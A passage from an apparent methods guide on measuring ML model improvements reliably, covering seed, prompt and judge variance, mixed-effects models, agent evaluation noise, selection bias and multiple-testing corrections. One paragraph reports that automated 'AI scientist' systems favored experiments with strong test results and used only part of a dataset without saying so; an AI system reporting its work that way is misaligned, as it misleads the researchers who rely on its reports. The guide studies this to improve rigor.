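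With one run and one prompt, the question SD of 42 includes the variation from all of these combinations, so using it to plan a larger experiment understates the plan's precision. If half of the question variance came from seeds changing which questions a model fails, the plan with three seeds, 400 questions and four prompts would have a standard error of 3.3 points, not 3.6. For the same reason, the run-to-run SD in the formula should include only real differences in quality between seeds. Otherwise, the formula counts some of the variation twice.

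Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that luck in the answers usually contributes more to the paired standard error than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the questions typically contributed less than half as much as luck did, so averaging many answers per question would more than halve the total standard error. In one comparison of two training runs on programming tasks, the gap was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per question and 3.5 when he averaged each question's results over five successive checkpoints. All his data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for refusals.

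He also offers a shortcut for researchers without paired data. On many tests, the paired standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score, so researchers can use the second to estimate the first. In the running example, the paired standard error is 4.2 points and the ordinary one is 4.6.

Other kinds of overlap make the formula too optimistic. If the questions come in related groups, there are effectively fewer of them. And if she wrote the prompt while developing the new recipe, she may have settled on a wording that suits it, a bias the prompt term doesn't measure.

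### A small crossed pilot

To estimate the terms, she can run a small experiment with what statisticians call a crossed design, in which every model answers every question in every wording. Suppose she trains three models with each recipe, matches them into three pairs at random, and tests them on the same 100 questions in four wordings. The table uses invented numbers to show the new version's gain in points for each combination.

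| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Pair 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Pair 3 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Mean | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

She first estimates the variation that neither the pair nor the prompt explains. For pair 1 with prompt A, the means predict a gain of 2 + 3 − 6, or −1. The actual gain is 1, which leaves 2 points unexplained. She squares the twelve leftovers, adds them up to get 28, and divides by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) to get a leftover variance of 4.7.

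The means for the three pairs have a variance of 16. Some of that is leftover variation, which would make the means differ even if all seeds were equally good. Each mean averages four prompts, so she subtracts a quarter of the leftover variance (4.7/4) and gets 14.8. Each pair contains two runs, so she halves this to get 7.4, a run-to-run SD of 2.7 points. The means for the four prompts have a variance of 8.7. Subtracting 4.7/3 leaves 7.1, a prompt SD of 2.7 points. (If a subtraction gives a negative number, she should treat that term as zero.) For the question term, she averages the twelve differences on each question and calculates the paired standard error from the 100 averages.

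The estimate of the seed term is very rough, as is any SD from three runs. The pilot is more useful for finding which term is largest. Messing found that a small pilot led to broadly the same advice as a full experiment eight times its size.

The seed term also takes the most compute to estimate. Sampling seeds act separately on each question, so five answers to each of 100 questions provide 100 small experiments on sampling randomness. In a simulation by Wang, an estimate of the seed term from the separate questions was about 500 times less variable than one from the five total scores. This shortcut doesn't work for training seeds, because one seed can make a model better or worse on many questions at once.

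Researchers who train models from scratch can find out which tests are noisy by comparing the last checkpoints of a single run instead of training more models. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Despite this correlation, the SD between checkpoints may not equal the SD between models, and short fine-tuning runs may behave differently.

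### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model does the same calculation with software, and it also works when some combinations are missing. It separates fixed effects, such as the difference between the two recipes, from random effects, such as seeds and prompts, which it treats as draws from a larger population. For each random effect it estimates a variance. In the notation of lme4, a common statistics package, the model for the running example is

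score ~ version + (1 | run) + (version | question) + (version | prompt)

The last two terms let the gain vary between questions and between prompts. Without them or the term for training runs, the software treats every answer as independent evidence about the recipe, so the standard error of the gain comes out too small.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) used such models to re-examine a fine-tuning method for summarizing news articles. The method's developers had reported a score of 44.38 on a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, against 44.16 for ordinary fine-tuning. When Hagmann and colleagues compared the best runs of each, the new method again scored higher, at 44.41 against 44.09. They then combined the three regularization strengths and two noise types from the original search with five new seeds,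 and averaged over all 30 combinations. The new method's average fell to 42.21, against 44.15 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The regularization strength accounted for 15% of the variance in the new method's scores and the training seed for only 0.7%, so running more seeds at one strength would not have revealed the problem. The seed's share looks small because it is a share of the variance in scores on single summaries, which differ enormously from one another. It still corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between seeds, several times the reported gain. She should therefore convert each share into points and compare it with the effect she hopes to find.

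The average over 30 settings is also a debatable comparison. Someone using the method would choose a good strength, just as a company would use one good prompt. But Hagmann and colleagues point out that the method's stated purpose was to make fine-tuning less sensitive to such settings, and the average is a fair test of that claim.

### How much the wording matters

Early work suggested that wording could matter more than anything else. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the format of a prompt could shift accuracy by as much as 76 points, as Messing reports. That is the gap between extremes, so switching to a different reasonable prompt typically has a much smaller effect. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) called for evaluations to use several prompts routinely.

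In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer and larger models still had the problem. They altered the questions in eight standard tests without changing the correct answers, for example by adding typos, stray spaces, irrelevant characters or a persona, or by having a language model paraphrase them. On the six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to individual words, such as a typo, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. The most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered the score of GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points. For five of the six open models, the most harmful paraphrase lowered the score by less than one point.

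Romanou and colleagues also report that prompt changes account for about half of the variance in most open models' results and over a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures aren't comparable with the 2.7% that Messing found on MMLU, because Romanou and colleagues divided up the variance of single answers, whereas Messing divided up the variance of the average score. If prompts flip answers on different questions at random, most of the flips cancel in the average. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and prompts cause half of the variance of its answers. If the flips are independent, its average score varies between prompts with an SD of only 0.9 points. Messing also used clean rewordings instead of typos. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so, as they acknowledge, their figures include ordinary sampling luck and are upper limits.

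A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This is a reason for caution in close comparisons, but the ranking changes even if only two adjacent models swap places, which can easily happen by chance when their scores are close.

A prompt affects a comparison between two versions if it helps one more than the other. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured this effect for the originality of models' ideas. The pairing of model and prompt accounted for 12% of the variance, slightly more than the 11% from repeating the same prompt with the same model.

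Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, at the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agents used 17 models and six harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools. He treats different harnesses as different prompts. Particular pairings of model and harness changed scores with an SD of 3.5 points, or about 4.9 points for the gap between two models. The leaderboard's error bars, which cover only repeated attempts at the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, all 16 pairs overlapped.

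Two versions of one model probably respond more similarly to prompts than two unrelated models do, so the 3 points in the running example may be too high. A pilot with four prompts and the two models she already has would give her a first estimate without any extra training.

### Different graders

On safety tests, the choice of judge can matter much more than the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing had three language models judge 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges responding differently to the wording of their instructions. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times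 as many judge calls. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the three judges took 120 times as many calls as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%.

These shares apply to the score of one set of answers. The judge's strictness matters less when comparing two versions, because its effect cancels out if the judge is equally strict with both. A comparison would be distorted if the judge favored one system's answers, and Messing's model has no term for that. This favoritism can be serious, as in the experiment mentioned earlier where a second judge reversed the order of two models. The researcher can check for it without generating new answers by having a second judge regrade the ones she has saved.

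Testing more questions with one judge can make an error bar less trustworthy. In another experiment, Messing used language models to pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with human votes. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often at 100 pairs of answers, but only 78% of the time at 2,000 pairs, because it had narrowed around a single judge's results. Averaging three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

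### Repeated attempts and computing limits

An agent's results also vary between attempts, because a small early difference can lead to a different solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The SD between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, so a published gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be noise. The paired question SD already includes this variation, so adding it to the formula as a fourth term would count it twice.

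The memory and processing power available to an agent can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports testing one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six settings for these resources. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points compared with the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources.

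Two effects produced this gain. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut crashes and similar failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while these failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing several large software packages, which fails under tight limits, while others write the mathematics themselves. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

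Running both versions with the same limits removes most of this error from a comparison. But if the new recipe makes the model use heavier tools more often, the gain will depend on the limit, and running more seeds won't average that out. She should report the limit as part of her claim, just as she would a fixed prompt. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

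Errors in a benchmark's tasks can largely cancel out when agents are compared on the same tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's approach in version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The version numbers show which old results remain comparable. Every model has to be run again after a change to the tasks or computing resources, but a change to the grading only requires regrading the saved answers. Likewise, if the researcher raises the memory limit after testing the old version of her own experiment, she has to test that version again before comparing it with the new one.

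## Allowing for having tried many variants

The researcher may have tried a dozen new recipes, rather than the single one considered so far, and written down only the best, which scored 76. The highest of several noisy scores usually owes part of its lead to luck, so it will probably drop when she repeats the run. Reporting it as if it were the only score overstates how good the recipe is. Statisticians call this overstatement selection bias, or the winner's curse.

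Testing many variants and keeping the best raises the chance of a false positive. A useless change has a 95% chance of failing a test at the 5% level. If a researcher tests 20 useless changes independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

### How far the best score lies above the truth

Suppose all the variants are equally good and their scores independently follow the same bell curve around the true value. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is below x. The best of n scores is below x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. We can calculate the average best score from this distribution.

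| Equal variants tried | Expected best score, in SDs above the truth | Chance that at least one passes at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% |

For example, a researcher writes 20 prompts that would all score 70% in the long run and tests each on its own 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the expected best score is 70 + 1.87 × 4.6, or nearly 79%. The chance that one or more prompts score at least 76% is about 91%.

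The bias is smaller if all the prompts answer the same questions. An easy set of questions then raises all 20 scores together, so only the part of the error that differs between prompts can help one beat another. If r is the correlation between two prompts' results across questions, that part has an SD of 4.6 × √(1 − r). The expected best score is 75.7% with r at 0.55, as between the two versions in the running example, and 72.7% with r at 0.9.

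Variation between training seeds has the same effect. If the run-to-run SD is 3 points, a single run of a useless recipe beats a single run of the old version by at least 6 points about 8% of the time. The best of five useless recipes does so 24% of the time, and the best of 20 does so 45% of the time.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, showed how much accuracy can vary by luck alone. He trained a small image classifier 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a mean of 90.02% and an SD of 0.23 points. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely treat a gap as large as the one between his best and worst seeds as a significant advance. He used short training runs to stay within his computing budget, and his accuracies were well below the best of the time. When he fine-tuned larger pretrained models on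 ImageNet with 50 seeds each, the best and worst seeds differed by only about half a point.

Picard's best seed was probably nothing special. The highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean on average. Here that would be 90.9%, slightly more than he found. He was more worried about people who search for a lucky seed without knowing it. Someone who keeps adjusting a model and keeps whatever scores best is also sampling new random outcomes, even if none of the adjustments matters.

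Automatic prompt optimizers run this kind of search quickly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) examines GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation questions about banking, GEPA reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the gain on 600 new questions was 1.2. On another task, sorting questions by type, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. With 256 validation questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made each score less noisy, and it also used up the computing budget after only three candidates, so GEPA had fewer lucky scores to choose from.

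### How much of the lead is real

Variants usually do differ a little, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let s be the SD of the variants' true scores and e the SD of the noise. The observed scores have a variance of s² + e², and the best estimate of one variant's true score is

average of all variants + s²/(s² + e²) × (its score − average)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the real differences have an SD of 1 point and the noise has an SD of 2, then on average 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of an observed lead is real. A recipe that scores 75 when the average recipe scores 70 is probably worth about 71.

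The researcher can estimate s² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of her scores. If the scores of 20 recipes have a variance of 13, and repeated runs of one recipe have a variance of 9, then s² is about 4 and the fraction is 4/13, or 31%. If the subtraction gives zero or less, she has no evidence that the recipes differ.

Hu and Tang checked the formula on instructions that language models had rewritten. For each set of four versions written by a model, they measured the best one's lead over the set's average. When they picked the winner on 16 questions, only 1–51% of its lead remained on new questions, depending on the model and task. In one test, shrinking the leads with the formula brought the average lead within 0.6 points of its real value, compared with an error of 5.0 points without shrinkage. Estimates from single experiments were much less precise. The formula also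 shrank winners' leads too little when a few rewrites were disastrous, because those rewrites made the usual differences look larger than they were.

The formula shrinks a score toward the average variant's score, which may be worse than the old version's. After the first rewrite of a simple instruction, only 4–39% of further rewrites helped. Suppose the average change lowers the score by 1 point, with s at 1 and e at 2 as before. A change must then score more than 4 points above the old version for its expected gain to be positive.

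Picking the best of many variants exaggerates its score less when the real differences between variants are large. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner that tried about 1,500 combinations of settings for one of their models. They retrained models with the winning settings and new seeds, and the winners' original scores were about one SD better than the average of the repeats. If all 1,500 combinations had been equally good, the expected gap would have been more than three SDs, so most of the winner's lead was probably real.

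Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when all scores are equally noisy. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, therefore predicts that uncorrected estimates will do well when someone only has to choose an option. If the researcher must use one of 20 prompts, she should use the top scorer, but she needs the shrunken estimate to decide whether its gain justifies 15 days of further work.

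Picking the best seed helps only to the extent that its lead carries over to new data. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that researchers should tune the seed like any other setting, especially for language models that are sensitive to it. But Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, found almost no benefit in two cases. They trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading model 370 times with fixed settings. The correlation between a run's validation and test scores was only 0.10 for one and 0.18 for the other. At those values, training five models and keeping the one with the best validation score raises the test score by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. When they also varied the reading model's settings, the correlation rose to 0.83, so picking the best run was worthwhile.

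### Three corrections applied to one list

If she has a p-value for each variant, she can make the test stricter to allow for how many she tried. The table lists invented p-values for ten recipes, from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
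| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the cutoff for each test. Only the recipe with a p-value of 0.001 passes.

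Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first two recipes pass, and the third fails because its p-value of 0.012 is above 0.05/8, or about 0.0063. Holm's and Bonferroni's methods both keep the chance of even one false success at or below 5%. Holm's never passes fewer results, so the only reason to use Bonferroni's is that it is easier to calculate.

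The Benjamini–Hochberg method starts at the bottom of the list, with the largest p-value, and moves up until the p-value at rank i is at or below 0.05 × i/10. It then accepts that recipe and every recipe above it. Here the fifth recipe is the first to pass, since 0.024 is below 0.025, so the method accepts the top five, including the fourth, even though it misses its own cutoff.

This method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted results that are false. *Controlling the false discovery rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) shows that this rate equals the chance of accepting at least one false result when every change is useless, and is lower otherwise. The method therefore finds more real effects but also lets some false ones through.

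Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, where the researcher will retest the recipes that pass and can tolerate some that don't work. If she relaxed it to a false discovery rate of 20%, she would keep six recipes from the list and expect about one to be useless. Holm's method suits a claim, where a reader will rely on each result separately. Hu and Tang used it for the hypotheses they had written down in advance. One reduction in overstatement, of 10.5 points, had a corrected p-value of 0.058, and they reported it as not significant.

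Comparisons with a single baseline are not independent, because a baseline that scores low by chance makes every variant look better. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid. Benjamini–Hochberg may also keep the average share of false results low, but the false results occur together, so one unlucky baseline can produce a whole list of them. Running the baseline more times is a better remedy than using a stricter cutoff.

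### Choices that nobody counted

All three corrections require the number of tests, which is hard to know. Suppose she tried five recipes, looked at three checkpoints of each, and scored each checkpoint with two graders, for a total of 30 scores. If the scores were independent, the best would be 2.0 SDs above the truth on average. Scores from one recipe tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure is between the 1.2 SDs for five variants and 2.0 SDs.

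A blog post, *Steps for Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg "False-Discovery-Rate" (FDR) Procedure*, suggests counting every test the researcher would have wanted to talk about if its result had been strong. A second metric therefore counts even if she never mentions it. Separate results for ten categories of harmful request count as ten tests, which have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success at the 5% level. If she sees the scores and then decides to leave out garbled answers, the results with and without those answers both count.

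The choice of which checkpoint to compare is easy to overlook. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The error curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell toward the end of training. When curves cross, a researcher who may stop at any checkpoint can make either optimizer look better, so she should fix the stopping point in advance.

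Software that runs experiments automatically also makes these choices. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two "AI scientist" systems, which plan experiments, run them and write a paper. Both systems favored experiments with strong test results, even when their training or validation results were weak. They also sometimes used only part of a dataset without saying so in the paper. Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such flaws. It judged 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, and 74% when it could also read the logs and code. A complete log would help a human researcher in the same way, because it would include the variants she has forgotten.

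### Why a fresh run is often simpler

A researcher who does a confirmation run doesn't need to count the variants she tried. She picks a winner by any method, then trains and tests it again with new seeds and preferably new questions. Luck with the original seeds and questions doesn't carry over to new ones, so the new score has no selection bias, whether she tried five variants or 500.

Retesting only the winner also lowers the difference required. With 20 variants, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.0025, so if the run-to-run SD is 3 points, two single runs would have to differ by 12.8 points to pass. A new pair of runs that tests only the winner can use a cutoff of 0.05, which requires a difference of 8.3 points. The researcher still has to decide how many runs to make, which depends on the size of the effect she hopes to confirm.

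Fresh seeds aren't enough if she chose the winner on one set of questions, because a prompt that happens to suit those 100 questions will suit them again. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends choosing the prompt on one set of labeled examples and reporting its score on another. It adds that nested cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data and retrains the model on each part, doesn't have its usual benefits here. A fixed prompt needs no retraining, so at a temperature of zero the model gives the same answers however she splits the data.

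A small number of extra questions can help. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of an instruction on 64 questions that had played no part in the selection, which took about a tenth as many model calls as the search. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, so they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. If the experimenter looks at the new questions and then chooses another variant, those questions become part of the selection too.

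### When one version gets more tuning than the other

Unequal tuning is a systematic error, so the advantage it gives one method can persist in a confirmation run. Suppose two training methods are equally good, and the scores of each vary with an SD of 3 points from one choice of settings to another. If a researcher tries 20 settings for the new method and one for the old, the best result for the new method will be 5.6 points higher on average. Trying five settings for the old method would reduce the gap to 2.1 points.

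Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM, a language-model design from 1997, with two newer designs that had better reported results. They measured perplexity, on which lower scores mean better predictions. In earlier work on a standard collection of text, the newer designs had scored 65.4 and 64.0, and an LSTM had scored 78.4, all with about 24 million adjustable weights. After Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same software and up-to-date ways of preventing overfitting, the newer designs scored 62.2 and 59.7, and the LSTM scored 58.3. The design that started at 65.4 improved much less than the LSTM. Melis and colleagues thought this was probably because its developers had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they called nearly unavoidable when someone is developing a new model.

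The problem persists in recent work on fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 papers that proposed or studied improved versions of LoRA, the method that trains small added matrices, and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants, all ten reached similar accuracy. On mathematics problems with one small model, the best and worst differed by only 0.84 points. One variant needed a learning rate ten times lower than plain LoRA, so any single rate would have favored one of them.

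Using the same settings for both versions therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 11 points on school mathematics problems at a learning rate of one millionth. Plain LoRA learns slowly at first, so it hardly had time to learn at such a low rate. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times as large, and gradients determine each change to the weights. Across the full range of learning rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants.

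A weak baseline can also account for most of a claimed gain in speed. Developers have claimed that their new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were at most 1.4 times as fast, and only about 1.1 times as fast for the largest models tested.

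In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) suggest reporting the amount of tuning along with the result, by plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. In one of their experiments, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, did better than a neural network with fewer than about ten settings tried, and the network did better beyond that. Readers can't tell which result applies to them if a paper leaves out the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 10% reported it.

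Bajgar and colleagues had proposed a similar measure a year earlier, called Boo(n), for "best out of n." They observed that papers usually reported the single best model, which favors groups that can afford more runs. With randomly chosen settings, the expected accuracy of their best reading model rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five. Boo(n) puts every method on the same footing by estimating the best of, say, five runs, however many its developers made. When the score used for choosing is also the one reported, and m scores are sorted from worst to best, the estimate is

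expected best of n = Σⱼ [ (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ ] × scoreⱼ

The five runs of the old recipe (65, 70, 71, 71 and 73) average 70, but the expected best of two is 71.4. If the new recipe's score came from the better of two runs, she should compare it with 71.4. This measure requires independent trials, such as runs with new seeds or randomly drawn settings, so it doesn't apply to a search in which each trial depends on the last. Dodge and colleagues also acknowledge that giving each method the same number of trials isn't always fair, because people may already know good settings for an older method.

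### Do corrections throw away real effects?

When some variants have real effects, a strict correction can discard most of them. *HDS 2. False discovery rate*, a set of statistics notes from the University of Helsinki, gives an example in which the true effects are known. At the usual 5% cutoff, 139 results pass, of which 90 are real and 49 false. The Bonferroni correction removes all the false results but leaves only 27 real ones. A cutoff that keeps the false share below 5% leaves 72 real results and 3 false ones.

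The payoffs from the earlier calculation show which rule is best. If each real effect gains 30 researcher-days and each false one wastes L days, the totals are:

| Rule | Real | False | Value if L is 1 day | Value if L is 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90 | 49 | 2,651 days | 1,965 days |
| False share below 5% | 72 | 3 | 2,157 days | 2,115 days |
| Bonferroni | 27 | 0 | 810 days | 810 days |

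When follow-up work is quick, she does best with no correction. The milder correction is worthwhile when L is above about 12 days. Bonferroni is a poor choice in both columns, but a published claim that others will build on could have a much larger L.

A deeper objection is that a good idea doesn't become worse because someone also tested 19 others. The shrinkage formula is consistent with this, since it has no term for the number of variants. With a prior of 10%, a change that passes the six-point rule is about 41% likely to be real, whether it was the only one she tried or one of a hundred. That figure depends on the 10% being right, though, and the failures are evidence about whether it is. If 20 similar ideas produce one or two successes under a rule with an 8% false positive rate, they have done no better than useless ideas would. She should then lower her prior, but a reader who sees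 only the successes can't make that adjustment.

Strict tests can also slow down a search. Hu and Tang let models improve their own instructions and compared two rules, one that accepted any version with a higher score and one that required significance at the 5% level. With 16 questions, the strict rule ended 7 points worse on one task for one model and 12 points worse for the other, losing most of the available improvement. None of the other rules they tested reliably beat keeping the higher-scoring version. Yet the scores from those searches greatly overstated the final accuracy. A researcher can therefore be lenient when choosing variants, as long as she reports a score from data that played no part in the choice.

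## Adding runs in stages and knowing when to stop

A researcher with 20 ideas can run each one once and use the rest of her compute on the few that look promising. She can be lenient at the start because a useless idea that gets through uses only a few more runs.

### Screening, then confirmation

Suppose 2 of the 20 ideas are real, and one run per idea gives her 80% power with a 20% false positive rate. On average, 1.6 of the real ideas and 3.6 of the 18 useless ones pass this screen, so about 5 ideas pass and 31% of them are real. She then trains each idea that passed three more times and tests it using only the new runs, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. About 1.5 ideas pass this second test, and 88% of them are real. The two stages take about 36 runs, while four runs of every idea would take 80.

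These error rates are realistic for ideas worth about 5 points, if the run-to-run SD is 3 points and she has run the old version often enough to know its average well. The screen then keeps any recipe that beats that average by at least 2.5 points.

The saving comes with a risk of missing real ideas. On average, screening loses 0.4 of the two real ideas and confirmation loses another 0.3, so she ends up with 1.3 and has a 13% chance of finding neither. Smaller gains are easier to miss, and an idea with a 3-point gain would pass the screen only 56% of the time. The table shows the effect of making the screen stricter or looser without changing the confirmation stage.

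| False positive rate of the screen | Ideas that pass | Total runs | Real ideas found | Useless ideas accepted | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 29 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 20% | 5.2 | 36 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 40% | 9.0 | 47 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 80% |
| No screen | 20 | 60 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 64% |

Going from 20% to 40% takes 11 or 12 more runs. If a real idea gains 30 days and a false one loses 15, as before, the looser screen is worth about 3 more days. It is therefore worth using if each run takes her less than about a quarter of a day.

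In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screened learning rates with one seed and then trained with two more seeds. For one optimizer, a rate of 0.004 did slightly better on the screening seed, but 0.002 did better on average over all three. Both differences in loss were less than 0.001, so either rate would have been fine. Their averages include the screening seed, which leaves a little selection bias. A researcher choosing among 20 ideas, rather than a few learning rates, should leave the screening run out of the average.

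### Adding seeds until the result is significant

A researcher who responds to a p-value of 0.08 in the confirmation stage by adding seeds and retesting until the p-value drops below 0.05 raises her false positive rate above 5%. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, cites calculations from 1969 for equally spaced looks at the data. Five looks give 14% false positives, 100 give 37%, and 1,000 give 53%.

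Even when a change has no effect, the average gap rises and falls as runs come in, so each look is another chance to catch it at a high point. An experimenter who stops whenever the gap looks large enough, and otherwise adds more runs, is therefore more likely to get a false positive. Five looks are still less risky than five separate experiments, which would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive at a 5% threshold, because each look reuses the runs from earlier looks.

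Miller (2010) calculated in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* that someone who tests after every observation, up to a limit of 150, will find a false effect 26% of the time. He knew of at least one testing tool that included code to stop automatically at the first significant result.

Early stopping also exaggerates the size of real effects, since an experiment is most likely to stop when chance has pushed the gap up.

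### Planning a second stage

The simplest solution is to choose the size of the second stage before the first one begins. If she tests only the new runs, as in the confirmation stage above, the usual 5% cutoff is valid. If she also counts the earlier runs, she needs a stricter cutoff. Pocock's method uses the same cutoff at every look: 2.9% for two looks, 2.2% for three and 1.6% for five. For ten looks it is about 1.1%, a figure that the statistician Klim McPherson published in 1974 (James Lind Library, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*).

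For example, a researcher could plan three runs of each version, then three more of each if the result is still unclear. If the run-to-run SD is 3 points, she accepts the change if the average gain is at least 5.3 points after three runs of each, or 3.8 points after six. This plan has a 91% chance of detecting a true six-point gain. With a gain of that size, she would use 4.2 runs per version on average, while a single test with the same power would need five or six.

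If the change is useless, this plan saves almost no runs, because she nearly always goes on to the second stage. To save more, she can also stop when the first three runs show no gain, which is a simple form of what statisticians call stopping for futility. She would then drop half of the useless changes at that point, which would reduce the average for useless changes from 5.9 runs per version to 4.5. The rule would discard a change with a real six-point effect less than 1% of the time.

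Another method, by O'Brien and Fleming, starts with a very high cutoff and lowers it at each look. For three looks, the gain must be at least 3.47, then 2.45, then 2.00 standard errors, compared with 2.29 each time under Pocock's method. The last cutoff is close to the usual 1.96, so the early looks barely reduce power, but only a very large effect will end the experiment early. If she can't say in advance when her runs will finish, she can use alpha spending, which recalculates the cutoffs based on when she looks. *Sequential Analysis* warns that her decision to look must not depend on the results so far.

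All these cutoffs assume that she knows the SD. If she estimates it from the same few runs, she needs larger gains, as in any small comparison.

### Wald's sequential test

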